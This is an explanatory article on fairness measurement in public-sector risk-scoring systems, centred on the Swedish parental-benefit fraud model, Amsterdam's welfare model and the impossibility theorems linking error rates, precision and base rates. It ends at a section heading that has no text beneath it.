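# Fairness and bias in automated scoring systems used for public services

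## How public services score people

Many governments use statistical models to score people who claim benefits, look for work or come to the attention of child welfare services. The score is usually an estimated probability, such as the probability that an application contains an error or that a tenant facing eviction will become homeless. Officials use the score to decide which applications to check or whom to offer help. A *scoring system* is the model together with the rule and the staff that turn its score into a decision.

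Agencies adopt scoring systems because they cannot check everyone or help everyone. The fairness concern is that some groups may be checked more or helped less, for reasons that have little to do with what their members did or needed. Judging whether this is happening and whether it is unfair involves arithmetic, law and morals. People often misunderstand each other because they use the word "bias" for all of these.

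### Where governments use scores in 2026

No one has a full count of the public services that score people. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, which covers the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries, describes fraud detection, chatbots and automated paperwork as already in use, while other kinds of prediction are still uncommon. Half of the public employment services in those countries use AI, most often to match jobseekers to vacancies, though some use it to assess people's risk of long-term unemployment early on. AOC's *The OECD's “Governing with Artificial Intelligence” report analyzes 200 real-world use cases*, a Catalan public consortium's summary of an OECD study, reports that about 60% of the 200 public-sector uses studied were still pilots or at a preliminary stage.

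Britain publishes more about its public-sector algorithms than most countries. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) counted 125 entries in the government's public register of algorithms, all but nine of them released since the start of 2025. Ugale (2026) notes in *Bias in the Loop* that US federal agencies increasingly use AI to detect fraud. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) cite 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America, with almost no public information on which are running. One child-welfare score in the region covered 3.9 million children.

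The law on these systems is still developing. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of applicants for a social grant unconstitutional, and that the government has appealed. The EU's AI Act classes many social security uses as high-risk, which requires measures such as risk management and human oversight. But Galdón-Clavell (2026) reports in *Applied and Filtered* that a package agreed in May 2026 moved the compliance deadline to 2 December 2027.

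### One application, from past cases to a new record

Ana, an invented applicant, asks her city for housing benefit. To build the model that scores her application, the agency had already collected several years of past applications that caseworkers had checked, and someone had chosen a *target*, the quantity the model should predict. In this example, the target is "application found incorrect". Each past application has a *label*, the recorded value of the target, which is 1 if an official found an error and 0 if not. The label records the official's decision, which may be wrong, because the official may have missed an error or treated a reasonable reading of a confusing form as one.

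The engineers also chose inputs, meaning facts that the agency has when an application arrives. Then they trained the model: a program searched for the weights on those inputs that made the predictions fit the old labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the computer adds up the weights that apply to a person and squeezes the sum *s* into a number between 0 and 1:

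score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a trained model starts at −3.0 and adds 1.1 for someone who has never claimed before, 0.9 for a bank account less than three months old and 0.4 for a private landlord. Ana has never claimed, has a new account and rents from the city. Her sum is −1.0, which gives her a score of 0.27 before anyone has looked at her documents. If the model fits well, about 27 in 100 past applicants with the same inputs as Ana had an incorrect application on record.

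The agency has set a threshold of 0.25, so the system *flags* her, meaning it marks her case for a check. With an older bank account, her sum would have been −1.9 and her score 0.13, and the agency would have paid her without a check. The threshold often depends as much on staffing as on risk. If the agency loses half its caseworkers and raises the threshold so the rest can keep up, the system flags fewer people even though the model hasn't changed.

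Next a caseworker reads the file, asks Ana for her lease and bank statements, and decides. Agencies differ in what they show staff at this stage. Staff who handle cases from the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a British fraud check on early benefit payments, see no risk rating.

Agencies rely on the difference between flagging a claim and accusing the claimant. In October 2026 a British MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the rates were for people with different protected characteristics (sex, ethnicity and other traits that equality law covers). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the benefits ministry, replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it uses no such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no breakdown by group. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal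 Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick claims for *review*, with staff making every decision. Both statements can be true, since a review checks accuracy and need not lead to an investigation. But a review still takes up a claimant's time and causes worry, and counting only investigations would miss these effects.

The caseworker's decision goes into the database as a new label, and Ana's case will be part of the training data when the engineers next retrain the model. Nobody checked the applicant who scored 0.13, so that case will have either no label or an assumed label of 0.

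Some automated decisions apply fixed rules instead of a learned model. Municipalities in Catalonia use a system that gathers data on households behind on their energy bills, applies the eligibility conditions for protected supply, and fills in a report for the energy company. The OECD classes it as deterministic, because the same inputs always give the same result, and contrasts it with probabilistic models. That contrast is a little misleading, because Ana's model would also return 0.27 every time it scored the same application. A learned model differs from a fixed rule in where its conditions come from. People wrote the Catalan conditions, and a household can dispute the outcome by showing that its income is below the limit. No one decided that a new bank account should add 0.9 to Ana's sum. The model learned that weight from the old labels, and different labels would have produced a different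 weight. Ana can prove that her application is correct, but she has no comparable way to dispute the correlation behind the weight.

### Scores that bring scrutiny and scores that bring help

Ana's score leads to scrutiny, but public services also use scores to decide whom to help. The thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes one such score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where rental assistance used to go to whoever applied first. The county now gets a weekly list of roughly 30 people who face eviction and are at high risk of homelessness, and its staff and partner organisations contact them.

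The difference matters because the two kinds of score do their damage through opposite errors. Here are 100 invented applicants for housing benefit, ten of whom sent in an incorrect application:

| | Application incorrect | Application correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 6 true positives | 14 false positives | 20 |
| **Not flagged** | 4 false negatives | 76 true negatives | 80 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

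"Positive" means the system flagged the person, and "true" means it was right about them. So a false positive is someone the system flagged wrongly, and a false negative is someone it should have flagged but didn't. The table assumes that someone knows the truth about all 100 people, which real agencies almost never do.

In a fraud check the people to worry about are mainly the 14 who did nothing wrong and now wait for their money while someone goes through their bank statements. The four missed cases cost the agency something. (They can hurt the claimant too, if the overpayment comes to light years later as a debt.)

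The same numbers could describe a score used to help 100 tenants facing eviction, ten of whom will lose their homes without help. A flag now means a phone call from a social worker. The 14 wrong flags lead to calls that weren't strictly needed, while the four people the score misses become homeless. Wrong flags still do some harm, because with 30 places a week each unneeded call may push someone else off the list, but the main harm now comes from the missed cases. A group therefore has grounds for complaint if a fraud score flags it unusually often or a help score flags it unusually rarely.

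It can be hard to tell whether a score will help or harm the person scored. A visit from child protection may bring a family support, or it may start a case that ends with the child in care. Galdón-Clavell recounts that Austria's employment service had an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, with gender and care obligations among its inputs. Whether a person benefits from being in a particular tier depends on what the service offers the people in it.

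### Bias, disparity, discrimination and injustice

In statistics, bias means error that is consistently in one direction, and calling a score biased in this sense is not a moral judgment. If a model gives a group an average score of 0.20 but only 10% of the group's applications are incorrect, its scores for that group are biased upwards.

A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups, such as a system flagging 30% of self-employed applicants and 15% of employees. An unbiased model can produce one. Self-employed people have irregular incomes and forms that are harder to fill in, so they may well make more mistakes, and an accurate model would then flag more of them. This doesn't settle whether it is fair to check people more because the state gave them a harder form.

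Discrimination is a legal and moral category. It is *direct* when someone treats a person worse because of a protected characteristic, and *indirect* when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The roughly parallel American terms are *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*.

A scoring system can still treat groups unequally after sex or nationality is removed from its inputs, because other inputs can act as *proxies*, recorded quantities that stand in for the missing one, as a postcode can for ethnicity. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) counts reliance on proxies as unequal treatment, which is broader than the usual understanding of direct discrimination. He also points out that a model may favour a group on one input and penalise it on another. The two effects can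 cancel out in the overall rates, while individuals still face different logic because of their group.

A gap between groups can shrink or vanish once an auditor compares people who are alike on some relevant feature, such as education in a hiring system. Ferrara treats such disparities as explained by legitimate features. An auditor can measure how much of a gap a feature accounts for, but someone still has to argue that the feature is legitimate. European law has no numerical threshold that would shortcut this argument. American guidelines from 1978 include the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate below 80% of the best-placed group's rate suggests adverse impact. Galdón-Clavell notes that EU and Spanish law have no equivalent, even though indirect discrimination is a well-established concept in both.

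*Injustice* is broader than any of these because it need not involve a comparison between groups. If an agency wrongly stopped the payments of one claimant in five, at the same rate for men and women and for every nationality, the errors would be unjust even though there would be no disparity between those groups. Courts can address such cases on grounds other than discrimination. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system for spotting possible welfare fraud, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life.

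### Unfairness from training and unfairness from use

The classic map of where unfairness comes from is older than most of these systems. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a biased computer system as one that discriminates both systematically and unfairly, so that neither a random glitch nor a well-founded distinction counts. They sorted such bias by its origin, and Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, restate the result:

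- *Preexisting bias* comes from society or from the individuals who shape a system, and exists before the system does. If caseworkers spent years going through migrants' applications with special suspicion, the old labels contain that suspicion.
- *Technical bias* comes from the limits of tools, from algorithms that people built for another context, and from forcing human matters into numbers. A form with a single box for monthly income misdescribes anyone whose pay changes every week.
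- *Emergent bias* appears in use, typically some time after the design is finished, because knowledge or values have changed or because the real users differ from those the designers had in mind.

For a model that learns from data, it helps to classify unfairness by whether it is present when training ends. Suppose engineers freeze the model at that point and use it to score new people just like those in the training data, and an observer knows the truth about each of them. Any unfairness the observer could find in those scores is *trained-in unfairness*, which the model acquired from its target, labels, inputs or sample of past cases. *Emergent unfairness* arises only from use, when the population changes, the scores influence the data that later versions learn from, or staff and procedures respond to the scores in ways that hurt some people more than others.

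Preexisting bias mostly becomes trained-in unfairness, since it usually enters a model through labels and inputs. It can also enter later, through a prejudiced caseworker who reads the flags. Technical bias is split between trained-in and emergent unfairness. If someone picks a recorded quantity such as past spending as the target to represent "need", the unfairness is trained-in because it is present by the end of training. If a model works tolerably in the city where it was trained but badly in another city that buys it, the unfairness is emergent because the problem starts when the model is moved.

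Later lists of causes fit the same division fairly well. Simon and colleagues summarise a 2016 list by Barocas and Selbst, whose causes (how designers specify the problem, training data, choice of features, and proxies) all take effect before training ends. Another list, by Danks and London from 2017, also includes "transfer context bias" and "interpretation bias", which arise when people move a system to a new setting or misread its output. Writing about American anti-fraud work, Ugale similarly separates flaws in the model from the habits of the examiners who act on it, such as relying too heavily on a risk score or looking for the kinds of fraud they already know.

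Emergent unfairness can become trained-in unfairness. This happens if caseworkers begin to treat a high score as proof of guilt and their decisions are then used as labels to train the next version of the scoring system.

Simon and colleagues relay the criticism that work on fairness in machine learning concentrates on preexisting bias and neglects technical and emergent bias. One likely reason is that preexisting bias is easier to test for, since anyone with records of past cases can check a model before launch for unfairness learned from its training data. Even that test is only as good as the labels, because a model that reproduces prejudiced decisions will look accurate when measured against them. Testing on past cases also cannot show what will happen when new people apply and caseworkers respond. Amsterdam's welfare-check model, for example, did well in testing but flagged groups unevenly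 in a live pilot.

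## Measuring who is flagged and who is flagged wrongly

To tell how a running system treats different groups, an auditor needs to know whom it flagged and what was true of the people it did not flag. Agencies rarely check the people who were not flagged. One exception is Sweden's benefit for parents who stay home from work with a sick child. Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, pays it to about 900,000 parents a year, at a cost of just under 9 billion kronor (Försäkringskassan, *Bidragsbrott*, 2025). The agency usually pays on the parents' word alone, and for years it used a machine learning model to choose whom to investigate.

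In 2018 the inspectorate that supervises the agency concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment", but the agency rejected this conclusion. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later obtained the inspectorate's data under freedom-of-information law, after the agency had refused to release the same dataset, according to the newsroom's *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*.

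The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The agency picked 1,047 of them at random, and the model picked the other 5,082 from 977,730 applications. For each person, the data show whether the investigator found a mistake in the application, but not whether it was deliberate. The reporters could compare people by sex, country of birth, foreign background (being born abroad or having two parents born abroad), income and education. They never got the model's code or its list of inputs, so they could measure what it did but not explain it.

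### Selection rates

The simplest measure asks how likely a member of a group is to be flagged:

selection rate = flagged members of the group / all members of the group

Comparing how often each group was flagged required the random sample, because the cases the model flagged don't show who applied. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, so Lighthouse Reports estimated that 429,614 of the 977,730 applicants were men. It found that women were more than 1.5 times as likely as men to be flagged. People with a foreign background were flagged at close to 2.5 times the rate of people with a Swedish background. People earning below the median income were flagged at 2.97 times the rate of those earning above it, and people without a university degree at 3.31 times the rate of graduates.

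These ratios are relative likelihoods, so they don't show how common flagging is. If the ratio for women was exactly 1.5, about 3,340 of the model's 5,082 flags went to women and 1,740 to men, or roughly 6 in every 1,000 women and 4 in every 1,000 men. Saying that women were 50 per cent more likely to be flagged shows how unevenly the model spread the investigations, but readers also need the difference, about two per thousand, to see how many extra women it sent to investigation.

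Lighthouse Reports sometimes describes the 977,730 as applications and sometimes as people. The figure is probably a count of people, since about 900,000 parents receive the benefit each year and many of them presumably apply more than once. The uncertainty affects the per-thousand figures but not the ratios, because dividing one group's rate by another's cancels out the total.

A high selection rate may simply reflect a high rate of mistakes. The other measures take account of whether the flags were right.

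### Estimating false positives from a random sample

For someone who filled in the form correctly, the natural question is how likely people like them are to face an investigation anyway:

false positive rate = wrongly flagged members / all members without a mistake

The top of the fraction is easy to count because investigators looked at everyone the model flagged. The bottom includes everyone who made no mistake and whom the model did not flag, and nobody checked those people.

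Suppose 2,000 self-employed people apply for housing benefit and the model flags 200 of them. Caseworkers find mistakes in 120 of those applications and none in the other 80. An auditor with only these 200 files can calculate the *false discovery rate*, the share of flags that were wrong, which is 40%. The chance that someone who applied correctly would be flagged is a different figure, and to calculate it the auditor must know how many of the 2,000 applied correctly. The auditor can't estimate that number from the flagged files, because the model selected them for looking suspicious.

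A random check solves the problem. If caseworkers pick self-employed applicants by lot and find mistakes in 20% of them, then 20% is an estimate of the group's *base rate*, the share for whom the target is true. About 1,600 of the 2,000 therefore applied correctly, and the false positive rate is 80 / 1,600, or 5%. In general:

estimated false positive rate = wrongly flagged members / (group size × (1 − base rate))

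Suppose the city also has 8,000 applicants who are employees, with a base rate of 10%. About 7,200 of them applied correctly, and the model wrongly flags 200 of those, or 2.8%. Among people who applied correctly, the self-employed are then 1.8 times as likely as employees to be flagged.

An auditor without a random sample can still calculate the *false positive share*, which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people in the whole group. In the example, it is 4% for the self-employed and 2.5% for employees, a ratio of 1.6. This ratio is lower than 1.8 because the denominator also includes people who made mistakes, and a larger share of the self-employed made them.

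Lighthouse Reports used the random sample in this way for the Swedish data. Women who had made no mistake were more than 1.7 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as men who had made none. The ratio was 2.4 for people with a foreign background, and above 3 both for people with lower incomes and for people without a degree. Women in the random sample did not make more mistakes than men, which rules out the most obvious explanation for the gap between them.

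The estimate depends on the random cases being chosen at random and on investigators treating them like the rest. If investigators look harder at a case because the model flagged it, they will find more mistakes in it, and the results for flagged and random cases will no longer be comparable.

### Mistakes the model missed

The opposite error is to leave alone someone who did make a mistake:

false negative rate = members with a mistake whom the model did not flag / all members with a mistake

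The denominator again comes from the random sample. The number of missed cases is the estimated number of people with a mistake minus the number the model caught. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to miss men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and people with above-median incomes.

Ratios of false negative rates can be misleading when a system flags very few people. In a random sample that the agency used to estimate fraud, caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications. If roughly that share of the 977,730 people had a mistake, that would be nearly 200,000 people. The model flagged only 5,082, so it would have missed at least 97% of them. Every large group's false negative rate would then likely be close to 100%, and the ratio between any two of those rates would be close to 1, which looks like equal treatment.

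The share of mistakes that the model caught is more revealing. Women were about 1.5 times as likely as men to be flagged, and flags on women were correct slightly less often. So if women and men make mistakes at the same rate, the model was about 1.4 times as likely to catch a woman who made a mistake as a man who did.

### Precision

An agency with a limited number of investigators wants to know how often a flag leads to something:

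precision = correctly flagged members / all flagged members

Precision is one minus the false discovery rate, and needs no random sample. It is easy to calculate from an agency's ordinary records, which may be one reason governments like it. (Lighthouse Reports suggests another, that it rewards catching mistakes even when the number of wrong flags rises.)

The Swedish model was 1.08 times as precise for men as for women. In the other comparisons, precision was higher for the group that the model flagged more often. The table puts the published ratios in the same direction, so a number above 1 means a higher rate for the group named first.

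| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | about 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below / above median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

Women fare worse in every column. People with a foreign background were far more likely to be investigated needlessly, yet flags on them were more likely to be right. An agency could accurately cite the last column in its defence, and a critic could just as accurately cite the middle one. Often the two measures can't both be equalised across groups at the same time.

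The agency also argued that its models are more accurate than random selection. An auditor can test such a claim by comparing the model's precision with the base rate in the random sample, both overall and for each group.

All these figures count a flag as correct if the investigator found any mistake. But the agency sent the people with the highest scores to "control investigations", which start from a suspicion that the person acted deliberately. If only deliberate fraud counted, many more flags would be wrong. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds in this benefit and referred 1,686 of them to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains.

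### Equal burden

Some researchers prefer to ask whether a group bears more of the investigations than its mistakes would warrant. Lighthouse Reports takes this test, called *equal burden*, from work by Petersen and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark. A model passes when, for every group:

the group's share of all flags = the group's share of all real mistakes

The right-hand side again comes from the random sample, in which 56% of people were women. If women made mistakes at the same rate as men, they accounted for 56% of the mistakes and, at a selection ratio of 1.5, received about 66% of the flags. Lighthouse Reports concluded that women, people with a foreign background, people without a degree and people on below-median incomes all received more than their share of the flags.

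In 2018, the inspectorate had used a similar test, which compared a group's share of the mistakes found through random checks with its share of those found through the model. The agency replied that it was unclear whether such tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment".

Equal burden allows a model to flag one group more than another if that group makes proportionately more mistakes. This suits people who think investigations should follow risk, but honest members of a group with a high base rate may still face more needless investigations than honest people in other groups. In the invented city, the self-employed made a third of the mistakes (400 out of 1,200) and, if the model flagged 400 employees, received a third of the flags. The model then satisfies equal burden even though its false positive rates differ by a factor of 1.8.

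### Chance, size and the four-fifths rule

The sample of 1,047 people represents nearly a million, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. Lighthouse Reports tested for this by *bootstrapping*. It drew a new sample from the existing records, putting each record back after drawing it, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. It then recalculated the gap between the groups, and repeated the whole procedure 10,000 times. The *p-value* was the share of those runs in which the gap was reversed. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and researchers conventionally call a result *statistically significant* when the p-value is below 0.05.

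A *confidence interval* gives a range of values for the gap that are compatible with the data, whereas a p-value doesn't show how big the gap is. (Strictly, a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.) The share of men in the random sample was 43.94%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 47%. If the selection ratio for women is 1.5, this uncertainty alone gives it a range of roughly 1.3 to 1.7. The whole range is above 1, so there is much less doubt about whether a gap exists than about its exact size.

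The finding that women make no more mistakes than men is less certain. The sample contained about 587 women and 460 men, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than about five percentage points when the base rate is near 20%. Suppose the true rates were 22.5% for women and 17.5% for men. The ratio of false positive rates would rise only from 1.7 to about 1.8, because most people in both groups would still have made no mistake. But women's share of all mistakes would rise from 56% to 62%, much closer to their 66% share of the flags. The result on equal burden therefore depends more on this finding than the result on false positives does.

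Older evidence makes this scenario less likely. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) reports, from a randomised experiment in 2006, that excess use made up 19% of women's total use of the benefit and 28% of men's. The experiment measured excess use rather than the share of applicants with a mistake, and it took place eleven years before the Swedish dataset, but its results don't support the idea that women are the riskier group.

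Whether a disparity is statistically significant depends on the number of people as well as the size of the difference. With millions of records, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can be significant but have little practical importance. In a group of 50 people, even a doubling of the selection rate may not be significant. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* quotes a British assessment from 2024 that found a "statistically significant" disparity for every protected characteristic it analysed in a check on Universal Credit payments. Without the rates, a reader can't tell whether those disparities were small or large.

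The four-fifths rule deals only with size:

ratio = lower group's rate / higher group's rate

In the Swedish data, the ratios between groups' selection rates are 0.67 for sex, 0.40 for foreign background, 0.34 for income and 0.30 for education, all well below the 0.80 threshold. The ratios for precision are between 0.83 and 0.93, so every comparison passes on that measure.

The four-fifths rule comes from hiring, where being selected is good. In a fraud check, the good outcome is not being flagged, which was the result for about 99.4% of women and 99.6% of men. The ratio of those rates is 0.998, a near-perfect score for the same model that fails at 0.67 when the rule is applied to flags. When flags are rare, an auditor who applies the rule to the people who weren't flagged will almost never find a problem, so it makes more sense to apply it to the flags. The rule also doesn't account for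 chance. If a model flags four out of 100 people in one group and five out of 100 in another, the ratio is exactly 0.80, and a single case could change the result.

### Groups in combination

Checking sex and background separately can miss what happens to women with a foreign background. In this invented example there are 100 people in each combination, and the cells show how many of them the model flags:

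| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign background** | 30 | 10 | 40 of 200 |
| **Swedish background** | 10 | 30 | 40 of 200 |
| **Total** | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The model flags 20% of both women and men, and 20% of people both with and without a foreign background. An auditor who checks sex and background separately will find no disparity, although the model flags foreign-background women three times as often as foreign-background men.

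Lighthouse Reports couldn't check for combined effects across characteristics. The inspectorate's data came in five versions, one for each characteristic, with no way to link the same person across versions. If the effects of sex and foreign background multiplied, foreign-background women would face almost four times the selection rate of Swedish-background men, but the real figure could be higher or lower. People without degrees also tend to earn less, so the ratios of 3.31 and 2.97 could largely describe the same people.

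Splitting the data further makes the estimates less precise. If a fifth of the 587 women in the random sample had a foreign background, the agency would have only about 117 people from whom to estimate that group's base rate. A rate near 20% would then have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. An agency that wants to examine combinations of characteristics has to check more people at random, which means investigating more people whom nobody suspects.

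The categories can also be too broad. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by the Swedish National Audit Office, points out that "foreign-born" covers people whom officials may regard very differently. It suggests grouping people by their own and their parents' region of birth, where the law allows an agency to use such data.

### "A human always decides"

The agency did not dispute the analysis's design or findings. Anders Viseth, who oversaw its fraud algorithm, told Lighthouse Reports (2024) that an investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. The agency also told Computer Weekly that people entitled to benefits "will receive them regardless of whether their application was flagged".

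This is a fair answer to the charge that the model takes money away from people, but not to the charge about false positives. In these data, a false positive is someone whom a human investigated and cleared, so the count already includes the human decision. The harm occurs before that decision. Lighthouse Reports notes that the agency withholds payment during an investigation.

The agency's answer does not fit easily with the internal equal-treatment test it had designed for its models. When the reporters asked why it needed the test if investigations harm nobody, it replied only that the test was "appropriate". In its report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), Försäkringskassan warns that people tend to trust a system's output and follow it uncritically. If its investigators do so, some of the mistakes they record after a flag may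 not be real, and the measured precision would be too high.

### What has happened to the model since 2017

The agency refused to release newer data, so nobody outside it knows whether the 2017 disparities persisted. In May 2025 it was still using machine learning for some of its risk profiles. In an earlier report to the government, the agency said it used machine learning "to a limited extent" (Försäkringskassan, 2025).

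On 19 June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into the checks on this benefit. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse Reports article among its reasons and asked which personal data the agency used and whether it had assessed the risks. The agency answered on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to resume. IMY closed the case in its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), dated 18 November, because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped. It made no finding on whether the model had been lawful.

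The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI rules. It added that it now receives absence data from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate. These records provide evidence about the individual parent, such as whether they were at work on a day they claimed for, whereas a risk score is based on how similar people behaved in the past.

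Other parts of the agency still use scoring. The agency's March 2026 report describes a pilot profile aimed at the 8% who, by its estimate, account for 80% of deliberate wrongful payments. The agency also says that, where it sees a risk of discrimination, it assesses AI systems for it before using them. Riksrevisionen found that the agency also screens the indicators in its risk profiles in advance, but was still developing a method to detect indirect discrimination in profiles already in use.

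Complaints are unlikely to fill that gap, because people can rarely tell why an agency picked their case. Between 2022 and 2024, the Swedish equality ombudsman received 41 complaints of ethnic discrimination concerning social insurance, unemployment insurance and student aid, and formally investigated none of them. The Swedish government has since told the ombudsman to help agencies examine the risks in their own decisions.

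## Why the fairness measures conflict

In the Swedish data, flags were correct more often for people with a foreign background than for other people. But among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were also more likely to be investigated. Prejudice or inaccurate labels can produce this pattern, but it can also occur with fair-minded staff and perfect records if one group makes more mistakes than the other.

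### One equation ties the measures together

Take a group in which a share *p* of applications is incorrect. The people whom the system flags correctly make up *p* × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. Wrong flags come along with the right ones, and precision fixes how many: at a precision of 60%, every six right flags come with four wrong ones. In general, each right flag comes with (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who applied correctly, turns that into the false positive rate:

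false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of risk scores for criminal defendants. It follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any system that flags people. The self-employed applicants in the invented example have a base rate of 20%, a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 70%, since the model caught 120 of their 400 mistakes. The formula gives 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.30, or 5%, the same false positive rate as before.

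Suppose two groups have the same precision and false negative rate. The last two factors are then the same for both groups, so the false positive rates can differ only through *p* / (1 − *p*). If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly.

Equal selection rates can also conflict with equal error rates. If a useful model finds the same share of mistakes in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of correct applicants, it will flag a larger share of the group in which mistakes are more common. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) warns that a study reporting only equal selection rates can therefore miss unequal error rates.

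### The first Amsterdam model

Amsterdam built a model to predict which welfare applications warranted an investigation. Lighthouse Reports obtained test results for the first version and published the first three rows of this table. The last two rows can be calculated from the first three.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| **False discovery rate** | 39.60% | 33.33% |
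| **False positive rate** | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| **Base rate** | about 47% | about 60% |
| **Share of true cases found** | about 44% | about 59% |

The model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all Dutch applicants (34.58% × 39.60%). Those people were 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who warranted no investigation, so that group must have been 53% of all Dutch applicants. The Dutch base rate, the share who did warrant investigation, was therefore 47%.

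With base rates this far apart, the city could match two of the three measures in the identity only by letting the third differ. Chouldechova lists the three ways of doing so. Here is what each would mean if the Dutch figures stayed as they were:

| Non-Dutch applicants get the Dutch... | What then differs |
|---|---|
| precision and false positive rate | The model finds 27% of their true cases, against 44% for the Dutch |
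| precision and false negative rate | The model wrongly flags 43% of those who warranted no investigation, against 26% |
| false positive and false negative rates | Flags on them are right 72% of the time, against 60% |

Matching precision is a bad idea here. If precision for non-Dutch applicants matched the Dutch figure of 60.4%, it would be barely above the non-Dutch base rate of 59.7%, so flagging these applicants would be hardly more informative than choosing them at random. Chouldechova also thinks letting precision differ may be the best option in some cases. The city chose to equalise the false positive share.

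### The same conflict in the scores

An auditor can also examine the scores before anyone applies a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: among the members of each group with a score of 0.2, 20% of applications are incorrect, and likewise for every other score.
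- *Balance for the positive class*: people with incorrect applications have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people with correct applications have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that no scores can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. A short version of the argument starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Call the average score *x* for incorrect applications and *y* for correct ones. Then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to

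*y* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. The left side is then equal across the groups, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the left side is undefined. Suppose incorrect applications average a score of 0.40 in two groups with base rates of 10% and 20%. Calibration then requires correct applications to average 0.07 in the first group and 0.15 in the second.

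The theorem applies to a caseworker's estimates as well as a model's, so an agency can't avoid the conflict by going back to human judgement. Relaxing the calibration requirement doesn't help much either. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), Stewart and colleagues showed in 2024 that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out full equality on every measure at once, but they leave plenty of room to narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. This did happen in Amsterdam, where the city's correction narrowed the gap in wrong flags and widened the gap in false discovery rates.

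Suppose better records let the first Amsterdam model avoid a fifth of its wrong flags and a fifth of its missed cases, in both groups. Every gap shrinks:

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | A fifth fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection rate** | 18.5 points | 17.3 points |
| **False positive rate** | 18.0 points | 14.4 points |
| **Share of true cases found** | 14.8 points | 11.9 points |
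| **Precision** | 6.3 points | 3.5 points |

Small differences in base rates cause only small conflicts between the measures. If two groups have base rates of 20% and 22%, and the model has a precision of 50% and finds 60% of the mistakes in both groups, the false positive rates are 15.0% and 16.9%, a gap of 1.9 percentage points.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows more generally that once an auditor accepts slightly unequal rates, a large set of models can satisfy measures that seem incompatible under the theorem. Chouldechova had similarly found in her own data that letting precision differ by a few points allowed a wide range of error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that meeting their conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But that result describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards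 zero, so it doesn't rule out an agency getting every gap down to a few points when the base rates are fairly close.

### The base rates come from officials' labels

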